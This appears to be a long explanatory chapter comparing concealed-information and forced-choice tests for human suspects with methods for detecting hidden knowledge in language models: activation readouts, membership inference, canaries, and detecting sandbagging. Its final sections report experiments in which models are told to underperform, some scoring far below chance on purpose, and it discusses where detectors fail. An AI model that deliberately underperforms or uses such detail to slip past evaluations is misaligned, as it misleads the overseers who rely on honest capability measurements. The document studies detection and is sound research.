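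A more serious objection is that the readout may have found something other than knowledge. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method called contrast-consistent search, which tries to find knowledge in activations without any correct answers to learn from. It turns each question into two texts, one ending in "yes" ($x^+$) and one in "no" ($x^-$). It then learns to assign each text a probability $p$ of being true, by making this quantity as small as possible:

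$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is small when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, as they should. The second term penalizes assigning a probability of one half to both.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that many things besides knowledge satisfy these conditions. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, and let $h$ be 1 if the question has it and 0 if it doesn't. Set $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. Both terms are then zero, their lowest possible value, whatever the property is.

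"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" shows that a readout meant to find what a model knows can pick up another feature of the prompt instead. In one experiment, each film review had "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end. Readouts meant to tell positive reviews from negative ones dropped to 50% accuracy, and many sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. When the prompt included the opinion of an expert called Alice, the readouts predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, Alice always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, and almost half of the readouts from contrast-consistent search predicted her wrong answer before she had given it.

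Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that the activations represent Alice's beliefs. In the film experiment, the readout may only have registered whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. Under either explanation, an examiner couldn't rely on the readout to detect what the model itself knows.

Dingeto replies that a recognition test compares the correct option with its decoys inside each question. A word added to the question, such as "banana", accompanies every option, so it can't favour the correct one. Dingeto also calibrates the readout on questions the model has answered correctly, whereas contrast-consistent search uses no answers. Readouts trained on correct answers worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments.

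The Alice case is harder to dismiss, because an option the prompt endorses may stand out whether or not the model has stored it as correct. Some sandbagging prompts name a wrong option, so an examiner should check that the readout doesn't just select it. Dingeto ran a similar check and found that the readout followed the concealed answer, not the wrong one the model gave.

### Whether the trace survives denial

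The studies of stored answers don't show whether a model still recognizes the correct answer when it is hiding it, because the models they tested were only making mistakes. Dingeto's experiments tested this, and the correct option usually remained readable when a prompt or further training made the model withhold it. There are still reasons to expect exceptions.

Telling a model to act ignorant could change how it processes a question as well as what it answers. Hopkins and colleagues raise the possibility that a model playing a company spokesperson holds different beliefs while in that role. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* addresses the same question and distinguishes a model that only plays a role from one that has adopted its beliefs. If the role changes the model's internal judgement, a recognition test could miss knowledge that returns as soon as the role ends.

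Training could also replace a model's knowledge instead of hiding it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that further training can implant false facts that behave much like real knowledge, although those that contradict basic knowledge of the world are less stable. A model trained to give wrong answers about viruses might partly lose the correct ones rather than only hide them.

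Training can make a readout much less accurate. One detector that Cooney and colleagues tested reads a model's activations when it replies to a question about whether it lied. The detector's accuracy was 0.85 when a prompt told the model to keep the user's gender secret, but its median accuracy was 0.65 on models trained to keep their secrets. This detector is designed to detect lying, so a recognition readout might do better, but an examiner can't assume that a readout calibrated before training will still work afterwards.

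### Whether the model has to believe the answer

Some philosophers doubt that readouts measure beliefs. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested contrast-consistent search and Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 method on a 30-billion-parameter model and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. They also argue that these methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if models have beliefs. In an online summary, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, they write that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical matter, and that a system may need to track the truth to achieve other goals.

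*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four requirements for calling something inside a model a belief. It should be accurate and coherent (a statement and its negation should not both be rated likely), it should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it. Accuracy or coherence alone is too easy to satisfy, as Farquhar and colleagues' proof shows for coherence.

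Existing readouts meet these requirements only in part. Orgad and colleagues trained readouts on each of ten sets of questions and tested them on the others. The readouts transferred between similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions, but otherwise rarely did better than the model's output probabilities, which counts against uniformity. Dingeto tested use by pushing the activations for a wrong option in the direction the readout measures, and this sometimes made the model choose that option.

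Newer evidence supports describing the most capable models as having beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single degree of belief from a model's answers and tested whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. The predictions were good for highly capable models and less good for weaker ones. The method uses only outputs, so it doesn't establish that any particular readout has found the belief.

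A recognition test often doesn't need to show that the model believes the information. Suppose the correct option in a WMDP question stands out because the model has stored what virologists would say, and has no view of its own. The model still contains the dangerous information, so a developer has the same reason to add safeguards. The objection has more force when the examiner wants to know what the model itself takes to be true, such as whether its user is a woman or whether it is being tested. In those cases, a readout of someone else's opinion would give the wrong answer.

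### How a model differs from a suspect

A thief reacts involuntarily to a detail of the theft, and the examiner knows in advance that this will make the fingers sweat. A language model has no such reflex, so its examiner must first find out what recognition looks like in that model, usually from questions it answers openly. Japanese examiners do something similar when they use a numbered card to see which bodily measures respond in a given suspect, but they choose among a few known responses. The model's examiner has to choose a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, which makes it easier to pick one unrelated to recognition. Further training can also change the model's response, which has no biological reason to stay the same.

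The subject matter also differs, since a police question concerns an event and most tests of models concern facts from textbooks. A model can't be an informed innocent about virology in the usual sense, because the examiner only wants to know whether it has the information, not where it got it. Informed innocents become a problem again when the examiner uses recognition to infer something about the model's history, such as whether a developer trained it on a confidential file that has since leaked onto the internet.

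A model is in some ways much easier to test than a person. An examiner can put each question to a fresh copy that hasn't been asked the others, so its responses don't fade with repetition as a person's do. Dingeto counts a question as known only if the model answers it correctly with the options in every rotated order. Repeating a question this way would be tedious for a human suspect and would give away the correct answer. But copies of a model are still one subject, so asking a thousand of them the same question measures that model's response precisely without correcting for a badly chosen decoy.

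The examiner may also have a version of the model from before the training that might have hidden or removed the knowledge, whereas a human suspect can't be tested as he was before the crime. Asking both versions the same questions controls for options that were always easy to guess. But this works only if the earlier version answered honestly, and outside auditors can do it only if the developer gives them access to that version.

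## Writing critical items and decoys

A question in a recognition test works only if the culprit knows the critical item and an innocent person can't tell it from the decoys. Details that meet both requirements are hard to find. A killer is more likely to remember the weapon than anything else in the room, but newspapers are also more likely to report it.

Ben-Shakhar cites an estimate that the FBI could have used the concealed information test in only 13.1% of its polygraph cases, assuming each test needs at least four questions. He doubts that a shortage of good questions explains why the test is rare in the West, since Japanese examiners typically come up with five.

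### Details the culprit will remember

Some of Lykken's "murderers" never noticed the chess set, and people also forget details they did notice. In three studies that Ben-Shakhar reviews, people who took the test one or two weeks after a mock crime had forgotten some of the details, which no longer produced a distinct response. These were mostly peripheral details, such as a picture on the wall, while central ones, such as the type of weapon, still produced large responses. Japanese examiners therefore ask about central features where they can, as Matsuda and colleagues report, and explain what each question means before the test.

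The examiner also has to decide how specific to be. If the robbers escaped in a Citroën, the options could be types of vehicle (car, train, bus) or makes of car (Citroën, Opel, Volkswagen). Japanese examiners often choose the specific version because the public is less likely to have heard which make it was.

Geven, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues (2019), in *It’s a match!?*, tested whether this makes guilty people harder to detect. Participants planned a bank robbery in pairs and memorised eight details, four of them general ("car") and four specific ("Citroën"). One member of each pair took a reaction-time test immediately and the other a week later. The test presented half of the details as the participants had learned them and half at the other level. These are the average extra times that the 136 people in the analysis took to respond to critical items:

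| Learned as | Tested as | Immediately | After a week |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Car | Car | 16 ms | 11 ms |
| Citroën | Citroën | 21 ms | 20 ms |
| Car | Citroën | −1 ms | −5 ms |
| Citroën | Car | −6 ms | −7 ms |

People who had learned only "car" did not react to "Citroën", which helps protect an innocent person who has heard only that the robbers drove off. People who had learned "Citroën" also did not react to "car", so an examiner can't rely on the vaguer question and has to work out how the culprit would remember the vehicle.

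This may be less of a problem with other measures. In an earlier study of bodily responses, people who had learned "apple" also reacted to "fruit", although less strongly. Geven and colleagues' participants had also rehearsed the details until they could repeat all eight, and after a week they still recognised 7.6 on average. Over longer periods people tend to forget specifics first, so a robber who remembers a Citroën today may remember only a car in three months. The experiment doesn't show whether the specific question would still work by then.

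Decoys can also be too similar to the critical item. Geven and colleagues describe an experiment in which eyewitnesses saw the culprit's face among others chosen to closely resemble it. The usual response almost disappeared, even though the witnesses were cooperating. Opel and Volkswagen are therefore better decoys for a Citroën than two other Citroën models. An innocent person finds all three makes equally plausible, and the robber can easily tell the Citroën from the other two.

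### Trying the questions out first

People who write questions are poor judges of what others know. Ashkenazi, Goldzweig and colleagues (2024), in *Successful use of the forced choice test for detecting concealment*, found this out when they prepared a test for students who would pretend not to attend their own college. In this forced choice test, people who deny having the knowledge must guess between two answers. The researchers and six third-year students wrote 115 questions, such as what the college president's name is and whether first-year students must take one or two sociology courses in the first semester.

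The researchers first gave the questions to 20 people with no connection to the college and kept only those that 30% to 70% of them answered correctly, which removed 24. They then gave the remaining 91 to 20 students at the college and kept only those that at least 80% answered correctly. This removed another 45, about half, even though fellow students had helped write the questions, and left 46.

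Earlier forced choice studies commonly used the outsider pilot, but Ashkenazi and colleagues knew of none that had tested insiders' knowledge while writing the questions. Skipping that test makes guilty people harder to detect, because a guilty person who doesn't know the answer is guessing honestly.

Pilots of this size are only a rough filter. If 75% of all outsiders would choose the correct answer to a question, it would still pass a pilot of 20 randomly chosen outsiders about 38% of the time. The 30–70% rule applies only to questions with two options. With five options, each should attract about a fifth of the outsiders.

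In a real investigation, the only insider may be the culprit. For a crime at a bank, Ashkenazi and colleagues suggest sending innocent people there at a similar time of day and asking them afterwards what they remember, such as the colour of the teller's shirt. If the police have already caught a cooperative accomplice, they can ask that person instead. For a test of membership in an organisation, an intelligence source inside it could say what members know.

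### When an innocent person knows the answer

A pilot test can show whether outsiders can guess the critical item, but not whether a particular suspect has heard it from a detective. In a 1992 experiment by Bradley and Rettinger, one group "murdered and robbed" a medical mannequin, a second waited in the laboratory, and a third only heard the details of the crime. The test easily distinguished the first two groups, but the third group also reacted to the details.

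Informed innocents often react less strongly than guilty people. In two later studies, however, the groups were indistinguishable when the test came straight after the mock crime. When the test came after a delay, the informed innocents reacted less because they had forgotten more. Delay therefore gives informed innocents some protection, but it also gives the details more time to spread. Japanese examiners advise detectives to request the test early.

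Researchers have tried several ways to protect informed innocents:

- **Asking about actions.** The guilty action test asks "Did you kill him with a knife?" instead of "Was he killed with a knife?", so that an informed innocent can truthfully say no. In one comparison this reduced false positives, but only to 50%. A later study by Gamer found no benefit.
- **Adding target items.** The suspect has to respond to certain other items as well as seeing the critical item and the decoys. This reduced false positives somewhat.
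- **Asking for more specific details.** This helps if only the general fact has leaked, but a guilty person may not remember the specific one.
- **Showing the items beforehand.** The suspect can then explain which ones they already know.

Japanese examiners use the last method routinely. They check media reports and investigation records, then show the suspect all the options and ask whether any is familiar or seems different from the others. If the suspect points to the critical item, they drop the question. Verschuere and Crombez found that showing the items first does not make the test less accurate. A guilty suspect could get a question dropped by claiming to have read the answer in a newspaper, but would have to admit knowing it and give an explanation that detectives could check.

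People recognise a crime detail, such as the knife used, however they learned it. The guilty action test therefore does little to distinguish guilty suspects from innocent ones who know the details, and detectives need other evidence to establish how a suspect learned them. Ben-Shakhar advises against using the test at all if the critical items have leaked.

### Applying the rules to a model

For a language model, the equivalent of the pilot with insiders is to test the model itself, or an earlier version of it, when it has no reason to hide anything. Dingeto requires the model to answer correctly in every rotated order, which is stricter than the 80% rule. The format should stay the same throughout, and the wording should match what the model learned, as with the Citroën.

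The outsiders are models that can't have the knowledge. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies this check to models that make predictions from tables of data, by running the same test data through a "blind" model trained on entirely different tables. If the blind model also seems to recognise the data, the data must contain some other clue, so only the amount by which the tested model outperforms the blind one counts as evidence.

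A language model trained before a document existed can serve the same purpose. For textbook virology, capable models that have never seen the facts are hard to find. A much smaller model is a poor substitute because it may also miss clues in the wording that a larger one would notice. An examiner can partly work around this problem by hiding the question and showing the model only the options. If it still picks the correct one more often than chance, something about the options reveals the answer. For example, the correct option may be longer or more carefully qualified.

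The examiner can also check the items with a simple text classifier. They train it on some of the questions, with the correct options labeled, and then test whether it can pick the correct options in the rest. The classifier has no information about the subject, so it should do no better than chance.

Many models tend to pick options in certain positions, such as the one labelled A, so the examiner should put the critical item in each position equally often.

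### Quizzes about books

Much of the evidence for these checks comes from attempts to find out whether a model was trained on a particular text, a problem known as membership inference. Authors and publishers want to know because developers rarely disclose their training data.

*DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is in effect a recognition test for books. The critical item is a verbatim passage, typically about 128 tokens long, and the decoys are three paraphrases of it written by Claude 2. The model has to pick the original. Duarte and colleagues presented the four options in all 24 possible orders, so 30 passages from a book gave 720 answers. They then compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy on books published in 2023 or later, which could not have been in its training data.

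On older books, mostly bestsellers, ChatGPT picked the original 72% of the time and Claude 2.1 73%, compared with 25% for guessing. Across five other models, the average AUROC (here, the chance that an older book scores higher than a recent one) was 0.92. Ten people answered a sample of the questions and got only 34% right, so the originals were not obvious to human readers.

Claude 2.1's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.88 when ChatGPT wrote the decoy paraphrases instead of Claude 2. Duarte and colleagues suggest that a model may be slightly better at identifying text it generated, and could then find the original by eliminating its own paraphrases. The model under test should therefore not write the decoys. *Copyright Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports errors in DE-COP's dataset and calls the data behind its evaluation questionable.

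A bigger problem is that older and newer books differ in other ways. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight collections of material that researchers had used to evaluate membership tests. For each collection, they built a simple method that looked only at the material and never consulted the model. It beat the best published result every time, although sometimes only just. These are four of the comparisons:

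| Collection | Measure | Best test using the model | Method using only the text |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Wikipedia articles (WikiMIA) | Training texts caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Books (BookMIA) | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg books | Training texts caught at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Research papers one month apart | Training texts caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

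Many of the clues were trivial. In the Wikipedia collection, the training texts were from before 2017 and the others from after the start of 2023, so the dates in an article often showed which group it belonged to. In the Gutenberg collection, links in the books' prefaces ended in ".htm" or ".html" depending on when the site had added the book. Even with papers written only a month apart, those from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a marker used in submissions to a particular conference.

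A membership test can therefore look accurate on these collections without detecting anything about the model's training. Some tests may still detect what a model was trained on, but the published scores are not evidence that they do.

Das and colleagues did not test DE-COP's own collection, which took 90 of its 165 books from the BookMIA list, but they expected it to have the same flaw. The flaw would affect DE-COP less directly, because a classifier that can tell old books from new ones still can't tell which of four versions of a passage is the original. But old-fashioned prose might stand out more among modern paraphrases, which would help a model pick the original even if it wasn't trained on the book.

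The human results count against this explanation, since people did better on the recent books. But some participants were not native English speakers, and Duarte and colleagues acknowledge that the more formal English of older books may have been harder for them. A language model would not have that difficulty. A better check would be to give the quiz to a capable model known not to have been trained on either group of books.

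*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives models the same kind of quiz on paragraphs from O'Reilly's technical books. It also compares books published before and after a model's training ended, so the same doubt applies. The quiz needs many passages to work well. When *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) applied it to 600 separate BookMIA passages, the quiz scored only about 58 to 63 out of 100 for GPT-3.5.

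### Better matched texts

Two studies from October 2026 show how much worse membership tests perform when the texts inside and outside the training data match properly. Both used OLMo models, whose developers publish the training data, so the researchers could check which texts each model was trained on.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched training texts with unseen ones on vocabulary and length, and where possible on date and quality. They also removed any unseen text if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. A classifier given only the texts then had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance. The best of 18 membership tests averaged 0.68. When the researchers undid the matching, scores shifted by as much as 0.42, more than twice the best test's margin over chance.

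In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) avoided the need for matching by setting aside a random sample of 250 examples from each of four subjects before training a model further on more than 2.5 million others. The held-back examples therefore differed from the rest only by chance. Classifiers that saw only the text averaged 0.52 to 0.53, and the best membership test averaged 0.558. DE-COP might do better, since none of the 13 methods in the main comparison was a multiple-choice quiz, but it would have to be tested on texts chosen as carefully.

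These weak results are less discouraging for tests of factual knowledge, because a model is more likely to retain a fact that appears in hundreds of textbooks than a text it saw once or twice among millions. Similarly, participants in a mock crime are more likely to remember the weapon than a picture on the wall.

### How a model can know a book it never read

Even with perfect decoys, recognising a passage doesn't prove that the book was in the training data. The model could be an informed innocent that learned the passage elsewhere, such as from a fan site. Famous books are widely quoted online, and Duarte and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised their scores.

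In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, so that "Leo Osborne" was just as likely as "Harry Potter". Even then, using "Harry Potter" as the critical item and "Leo Osborne" as the decoy would not reliably show whether a model was trained on the books. If a developer removed every word of the books from the training data, the model would probably still prefer "Harry Potter", because it would have learned the name from Wikipedia, reviews and news stories.

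The same problem arises if a newspaper uses unpublished drafts of an article as decoys, because the published version is usually more polished and other websites may have quoted it. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can calculate the test's false positive rate without knowing how the model would have behaved if the developer had left the article out of the training data. Finding out would require retraining the model without the article, which outsiders can't do with a commercial model.

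They accept some other kinds of evidence, such as getting the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt. They also say that a tester can make a recognition test sound by choosing the critical item at random and making sure that nobody has a reason to repeat it.

### Planting a random string

A newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to the hidden code of an article's web page. Readers wouldn't see the number, so they wouldn't discuss it, but a program collecting training data might copy it. The newspaper could later check whether a model assigns that number a higher probability than other numbers that could have been drawn. Those other numbers are good decoys because each was equally likely to become the critical item.

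If the model never encountered the number, its ranking of the candidates can't depend on which one the newspaper drew, so the chance that the true number is among the model's top $k$ out of $N$ candidates is at most $k/N$. This holds even if the model strongly favors some numbers, such as 123456789, because the newspaper is unlikely to have drawn them. Researchers can calculate this bound without retraining the model.

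Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a measure called exposure for this purpose. The examiner ranks all $N$ candidates from most to least probable according to the model, finds the rank $r$ of the true one, and calculates:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 N - \log_2 r$$

In one experiment, they added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a collection of financial news and trained a small language model on it. There were a billion possible nine-digit numbers, and the model ranked the true one first:

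$$\log_2(1{,}000{,}000{,}000) - \log_2(1) \approx 29.9$$

This is the highest exposure possible with a billion candidates. If the number had ranked millionth, its exposure would have been about 10. A rank in the middle gives an exposure of 1, and Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, confirms that exposure should be about 1 when a model has memorised nothing.

Each extra point of exposure halves the number of candidates that rank at least as high as the true one. By the $k/N$ rule, if the model was not trained on the string, the chance of an exposure of $e$ or more is therefore at most $2^{-e}$. An exposure of 10 or more would happen by luck less than once in a thousand tests.

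The model gave the true number about 15 times the probability of the next most likely number, 281265117, which differs by one digit. But someone who typed "The random number is" and let the model continue with the most likely digit at each step would not have found the true number, because it starts with 2 and the most likely first digit was 0.

Jagielski describes the usual way to avoid ranking a billion candidates, which is to compare the true string with a random sample of the others. With 1,000 decoys, however, the exposure can't exceed about 10. Carlini and colleagues also estimate higher values by fitting a curve to the sample, but these estimates depend on how well the curve fits.

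How well a model memorises a string depends partly on how often it appears. Carlini and colleagues planted random phrases among a billion training sequences for Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. The rarest phrases were not measurably memorised, and a phrase that appeared 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10. A translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorised a planted number after four appearances. A low exposure therefore doesn't show that a string was absent from the training data.

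*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses this method to rank secret codes planted in the examples used for further training. The ranking can reveal slight memorisation even when the model never writes the code in its answers.

Planting has to happen before training, so it can't show whether an existing model knows how to grow a virus. A positive result also doesn't identify which copy of a web page the developer used, since someone may have reposted the whole page with the hidden number in it. But a developer testing an unlearning method can plant something first and then know exactly what the model should have forgotten.

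### An example question for a model

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on a document, remove the knowledge by unlearning, and check whether it has gone. The developer invents a bridge, so that the model can't have learned about it elsewhere, and writes this question before writing the document:

*According to the Marlow Ferry Bridge inspection report, what should the council replace first?*

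- a handrail
- a drainpipe
- a lamp post
- a road sign
- a kerbstone

A random number generator picks the critical item, in this case the drainpipe. The developer then writes the inspection report, naming the drainpipe in both the summary and the details, and trains the model on several versions of the report. Models may well rate handrails as more important than drainpipes, but this can't have influenced the draw.

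The random draw doesn't guarantee that this particular question is a good one, so the developer still checks it before the unlearning:

| What could go wrong | Check | Keep the question if |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the detail | Ask it openly before the unlearning | It picks the drainpipe wherever that option appears in the list |
| The drainpipe is easy to guess | Ask equally capable models that never saw the report | They pick it about one time in five |
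| The wording gives the answer away | Show those models the options without the question | They still pick it about one time in five |
| The model learned a different description | Search the report for other terms | It always has "drainpipe", never "gutter" or "plastic pipe" |
| The answer appears elsewhere | Search the other training data and the test prompt | Neither connects the bridge with a drainpipe |

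Five versions of the list are enough to put each option in each position once. The text classifier needs more than one question to learn from, so the developer runs it on the whole set of questions.

The set should contain several questions, each about a different detail and with its own random draw. A model with no knowledge of the report has a 1 in 5 chance of picking the drainpipe, but only a 1 in 3,125 chance of picking the critical item in all of five such questions. The developer should also keep the questions and answers off the internet. Otherwise a later model could learn about the drainpipe from the test rather than the report.

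## Forced choice: wrong answers more often than chance

An examiner who can't measure a subject's bodily responses or activations can still learn from the answers. In a forced choice test, a subject who claims not to know the right answer has to choose one anyway. Someone who really doesn't know the answers will get about half of a long list of two-option questions right. Someone who recognises the right answers and keeps avoiding them will get fewer right, and if the score is low enough, bad luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

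The method comes from medicine, where examiners used it to catch patients faking symptoms. Ashkenazi and colleagues trace it to a 1975 paper on feigned deafness, and later researchers adapted it to feigned memory loss. An examiner might show a patient a number, wait a little, and ask which of two numbers it was. Even a patient with no memory of the number should be right about half the time. Psychologists then tried the test on people who deny knowing about a crime. An innocent person who knows details of the crime and is afraid of looking guilty may avoid the right answers too.

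On a two-option test, a score far below half is nearly conclusive evidence that someone is deliberately choosing wrong answers. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) points out that few people who fake symptoms score that low, so clinicians combine several tests instead of relying on one low score.

### Students who denied attending their own college

Ashkenazi and colleagues told 277 first-year psychology students that someone at their college had committed a serious crime. Each student then had a video call with an interviewer and had to deny studying there. Students who convinced the interviewer would supposedly enter a draw for 500 shekels (about $150), and the others would have to do a tedious writing task. The interviewer read out the 46 two-option questions that the researchers had piloted on outsiders and on other students, and asked the student to pick an answer or guess.

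A person who knew nothing about the college would get 23 right on average. The students averaged 19.9. The researchers classified anyone with 16 or fewer correct answers as lying, which caught 86 of the 277 students (31%). In seven earlier studies of mock crimes, the test caught 27% to 59% of liars.

The AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. But all 277 students were lying, so they were compared with hypothetical innocent people whose answers were modeled as coin tosses.

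The students' scores also varied far more than guessing would produce, with a standard deviation of 7.5 instead of 3.4. Some students probably chose too many right answers while trying not to choose too few. A score of 35 would be as unlikely from guessing as a score of 11, but the scoring rule flagged only low scores.

### Calculating the cut-off

Suppose an innocent person answers $n$ questions and has a chance $p$ of guessing each one correctly. The probability of getting $c$ or fewer right is:

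$$P(X \le c) = \sum_{k=0}^{c} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

An innocent person who guesses on 46 two-option questions ($n = 46$, $p = 1/2$) has a 2.7% chance of getting 16 or fewer right and a 5.2% chance of getting 17 or fewer right. Sixteen is therefore the highest cut-off with a false-positive rate below 5%.

Tests for language models often have four options. With 100 such questions, $p = 1/4$ and a guesser averages 25 correct answers. The probability of 17 or fewer is 3.8%, and of 18 or fewer is 6.3%, so the cut-off would be 17.

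A subject can be caught without avoiding every correct answer. Someone who deliberately answers 30% of the two-option questions wrongly and picks at random on the rest will average 16 correct answers out of 46, which is the cut-off. On the four-option test, the equivalent figure is 32%. A subject who avoids fewer correct answers than this will usually escape detection, and one who picks at random throughout is indistinguishable from an innocent person.

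People find it hard to produce random-looking answers, so the researchers also counted runs. A run is an unbroken stretch of right answers or of wrong answers, so the sequence wrong, wrong, right, wrong, right, right has four. Some liars alternate between right and wrong too often, which produces too many runs. Others begin with a long string of wrong answers, realise it looks suspicious, and make up for it with a string of right ones, which produces too few. Flagging anyone with fewer than 18 or more than 28 runs caught another 28 students and raised the detection rate to 41%.

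This improvement is less impressive than it looks. In a random sequence, each answer after the first has an even chance of starting a new run, so the rule would also flag about 10% of people who were really guessing, compared with the 15% it flagged among students who had passed the first test. Using both rules would raise the share of innocent people accused from 2.7% to about 13%. In two earlier mock-crime studies, counting runs had not caught anyone new.

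### Small language models told to underperform

In April 2026, Cacioli tried the method on three small language models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a graduate-level test, and each had ten options, so guessing would get 10% right. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects (physics, law, psychology and economics) under four conditions, which makes 24,000 answers.

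In the first condition, the models answered honestly. In the second, they were instructed to "deliberately underperform" and to act like a much weaker model. In the third, the instructions were more specific, such as to answer as a struggling student or to pick the option least likely to be correct. In the fourth, the prompt included a warning that the test was high-stakes but no instruction to do badly.

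When told to underperform, none of the models scored below the 10% expected by chance in any subject. The lowest of the 12 scores was 15.6%, for Llama in law.

One possible explanation is that the models knew too few of the answers. Their honest scores in physics and law were only 26% to 34%. If a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, an honest score of 30% means it knows about 22% of the answers. A model that avoided all of those and guessed the rest would score nearly 8%, but Cacioli required roughly 6% or less for a significant result. The test might therefore have missed perfect avoidance in these two subjects.

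That can't explain the results in psychology and economics, where honest scores were 49% to 63%. Perfect avoidance would have lowered scores to about 4% to 6%, but the models got 30% to 62% right.

Qwen and Phi mostly did not follow the instruction, giving the same answer as in the honest condition on 61% to 89% of questions, depending on the subject. Llama followed it and got wrong 35% to 70% of the questions it had answered correctly before. But it did this largely by favouring two positions in the list, with 32% of its answers being E and 26% F. When the correct physics answer was E, being told to underperform raised its accuracy by 33 percentage points.

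Qwen and Phi could avoid right answers when the instruction was clearer. When told to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen scored between 2.4% and 12%, Phi between 3% and 8.4%, and Llama between 11% and 34%. Qwen and Phi therefore had the ability, but the instruction to "underperform" did not lead them to use it. Llama may have been unable to avoid right answers reliably.

### Changing the order and the instruction

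The original order of the options might have caused Llama's preference for E and F, for instance if the wrong answers there were unusually tempting. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli gave the same three models 2,000 questions in the original order and again with the options rotated by a random number of places. Only Llama underperformed by much, with its accuracy falling from 38% to 22%. It answered E on 51% of questions in the original order and on 50% after rotation, although the text of option E had changed in every question. It was right 72% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A.

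The evidence on individual questions is weaker. Before the experiment, Cacioli decided to count the position effect as confirmed only if Llama gave the same letter before and after rotation on more than half of the questions. It did so on 37%. Llama's overall preference for the middle of the list was stable, but its answers to particular questions often moved between E, F and G.

A second follow-up, *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026), tested whether a more precise instruction would make small models avoid the right answer. Llama-3-8B and the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B answered the same 2,000 questions honestly and under six other instructions:

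| Instruction | Llama 3: correct | Llama 3: answers at its favourite position | Llama 3.1: correct | Llama 3.1: answers at its favourite position |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer honestly | 38.4% | 14.4% | 40.8% | 15.1% |
| Vague request to do badly | 29.9% | 23.2% | 32.6% | 25.0% |
| Deliberately underperform | 21.7% | 49.6% | 22.3% | 64.3% |
| Imitate a less capable model | 14.2% | 53.3% | 18.5% | 72.1% |
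| Give an incorrect answer | 13.5% | 32.7% | 18.2% | 28.7% |
| Find the right answer, then avoid it | 9.9% | 99.9% | 12.8% | 87.4% |
| Pick the least likely option | 16.9% | 35.5% | 18.4% | 57.4% |

Telling the models to find the right answer and then avoid it, which is the behavior a forced choice test looks for, had the opposite effect. Both models chose option I almost every time. They also chose I when the prompt described the answer format but contained no question. By always choosing I, Llama 3 scored 9.9%, the score expected from guessing.

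To avoid the correct answer, a model has to identify it and then choose another. Models of this size may not manage both steps when they can only reply with a single letter, and they might do better if they could first write down which option is correct. Cacioli's experiments can't separate this explanation from others, such as an effect of the compression that made the models small enough to run on one graphics card.

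Cacioli suggests checking whether answers are unusually concentrated at one position, rather than whether the score is below chance. This test would have caught Llama easily, and it requires only the model's answers. But nobody has measured how often other stressful prompts produce the same concentration in models that aren't underperforming. The favoured position can also change between experiments. Phi favoured J in the first study and D in the second.

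Counting runs of right or wrong answers wouldn't have helped. A student who has just given ten wrong answers may add a few right ones to compensate, but the model couldn't do this, because it got each question in a new conversation and couldn't see its earlier answers.

### Larger models that do score below chance

Some evidence already suggested that language models could avoid right answers. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) told models to answer questions incorrectly, then added random noise to their weights to see whether their scores would recover. On a set of school science questions, Phi-3-medium's best score with noise was about ten times its score without noise. Since no score can exceed 100%, its score without noise was at most about 10%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

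More capable models can go lower still. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer 250 four-option questions at a given percentage of their normal ability:

| Requested level | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
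| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | not tested |

A score of 1.2% is three correct answers out of 250. The probability that a guesser would do so badly is less than one in a billion billion, so both models must have used the right answers to avoid them.

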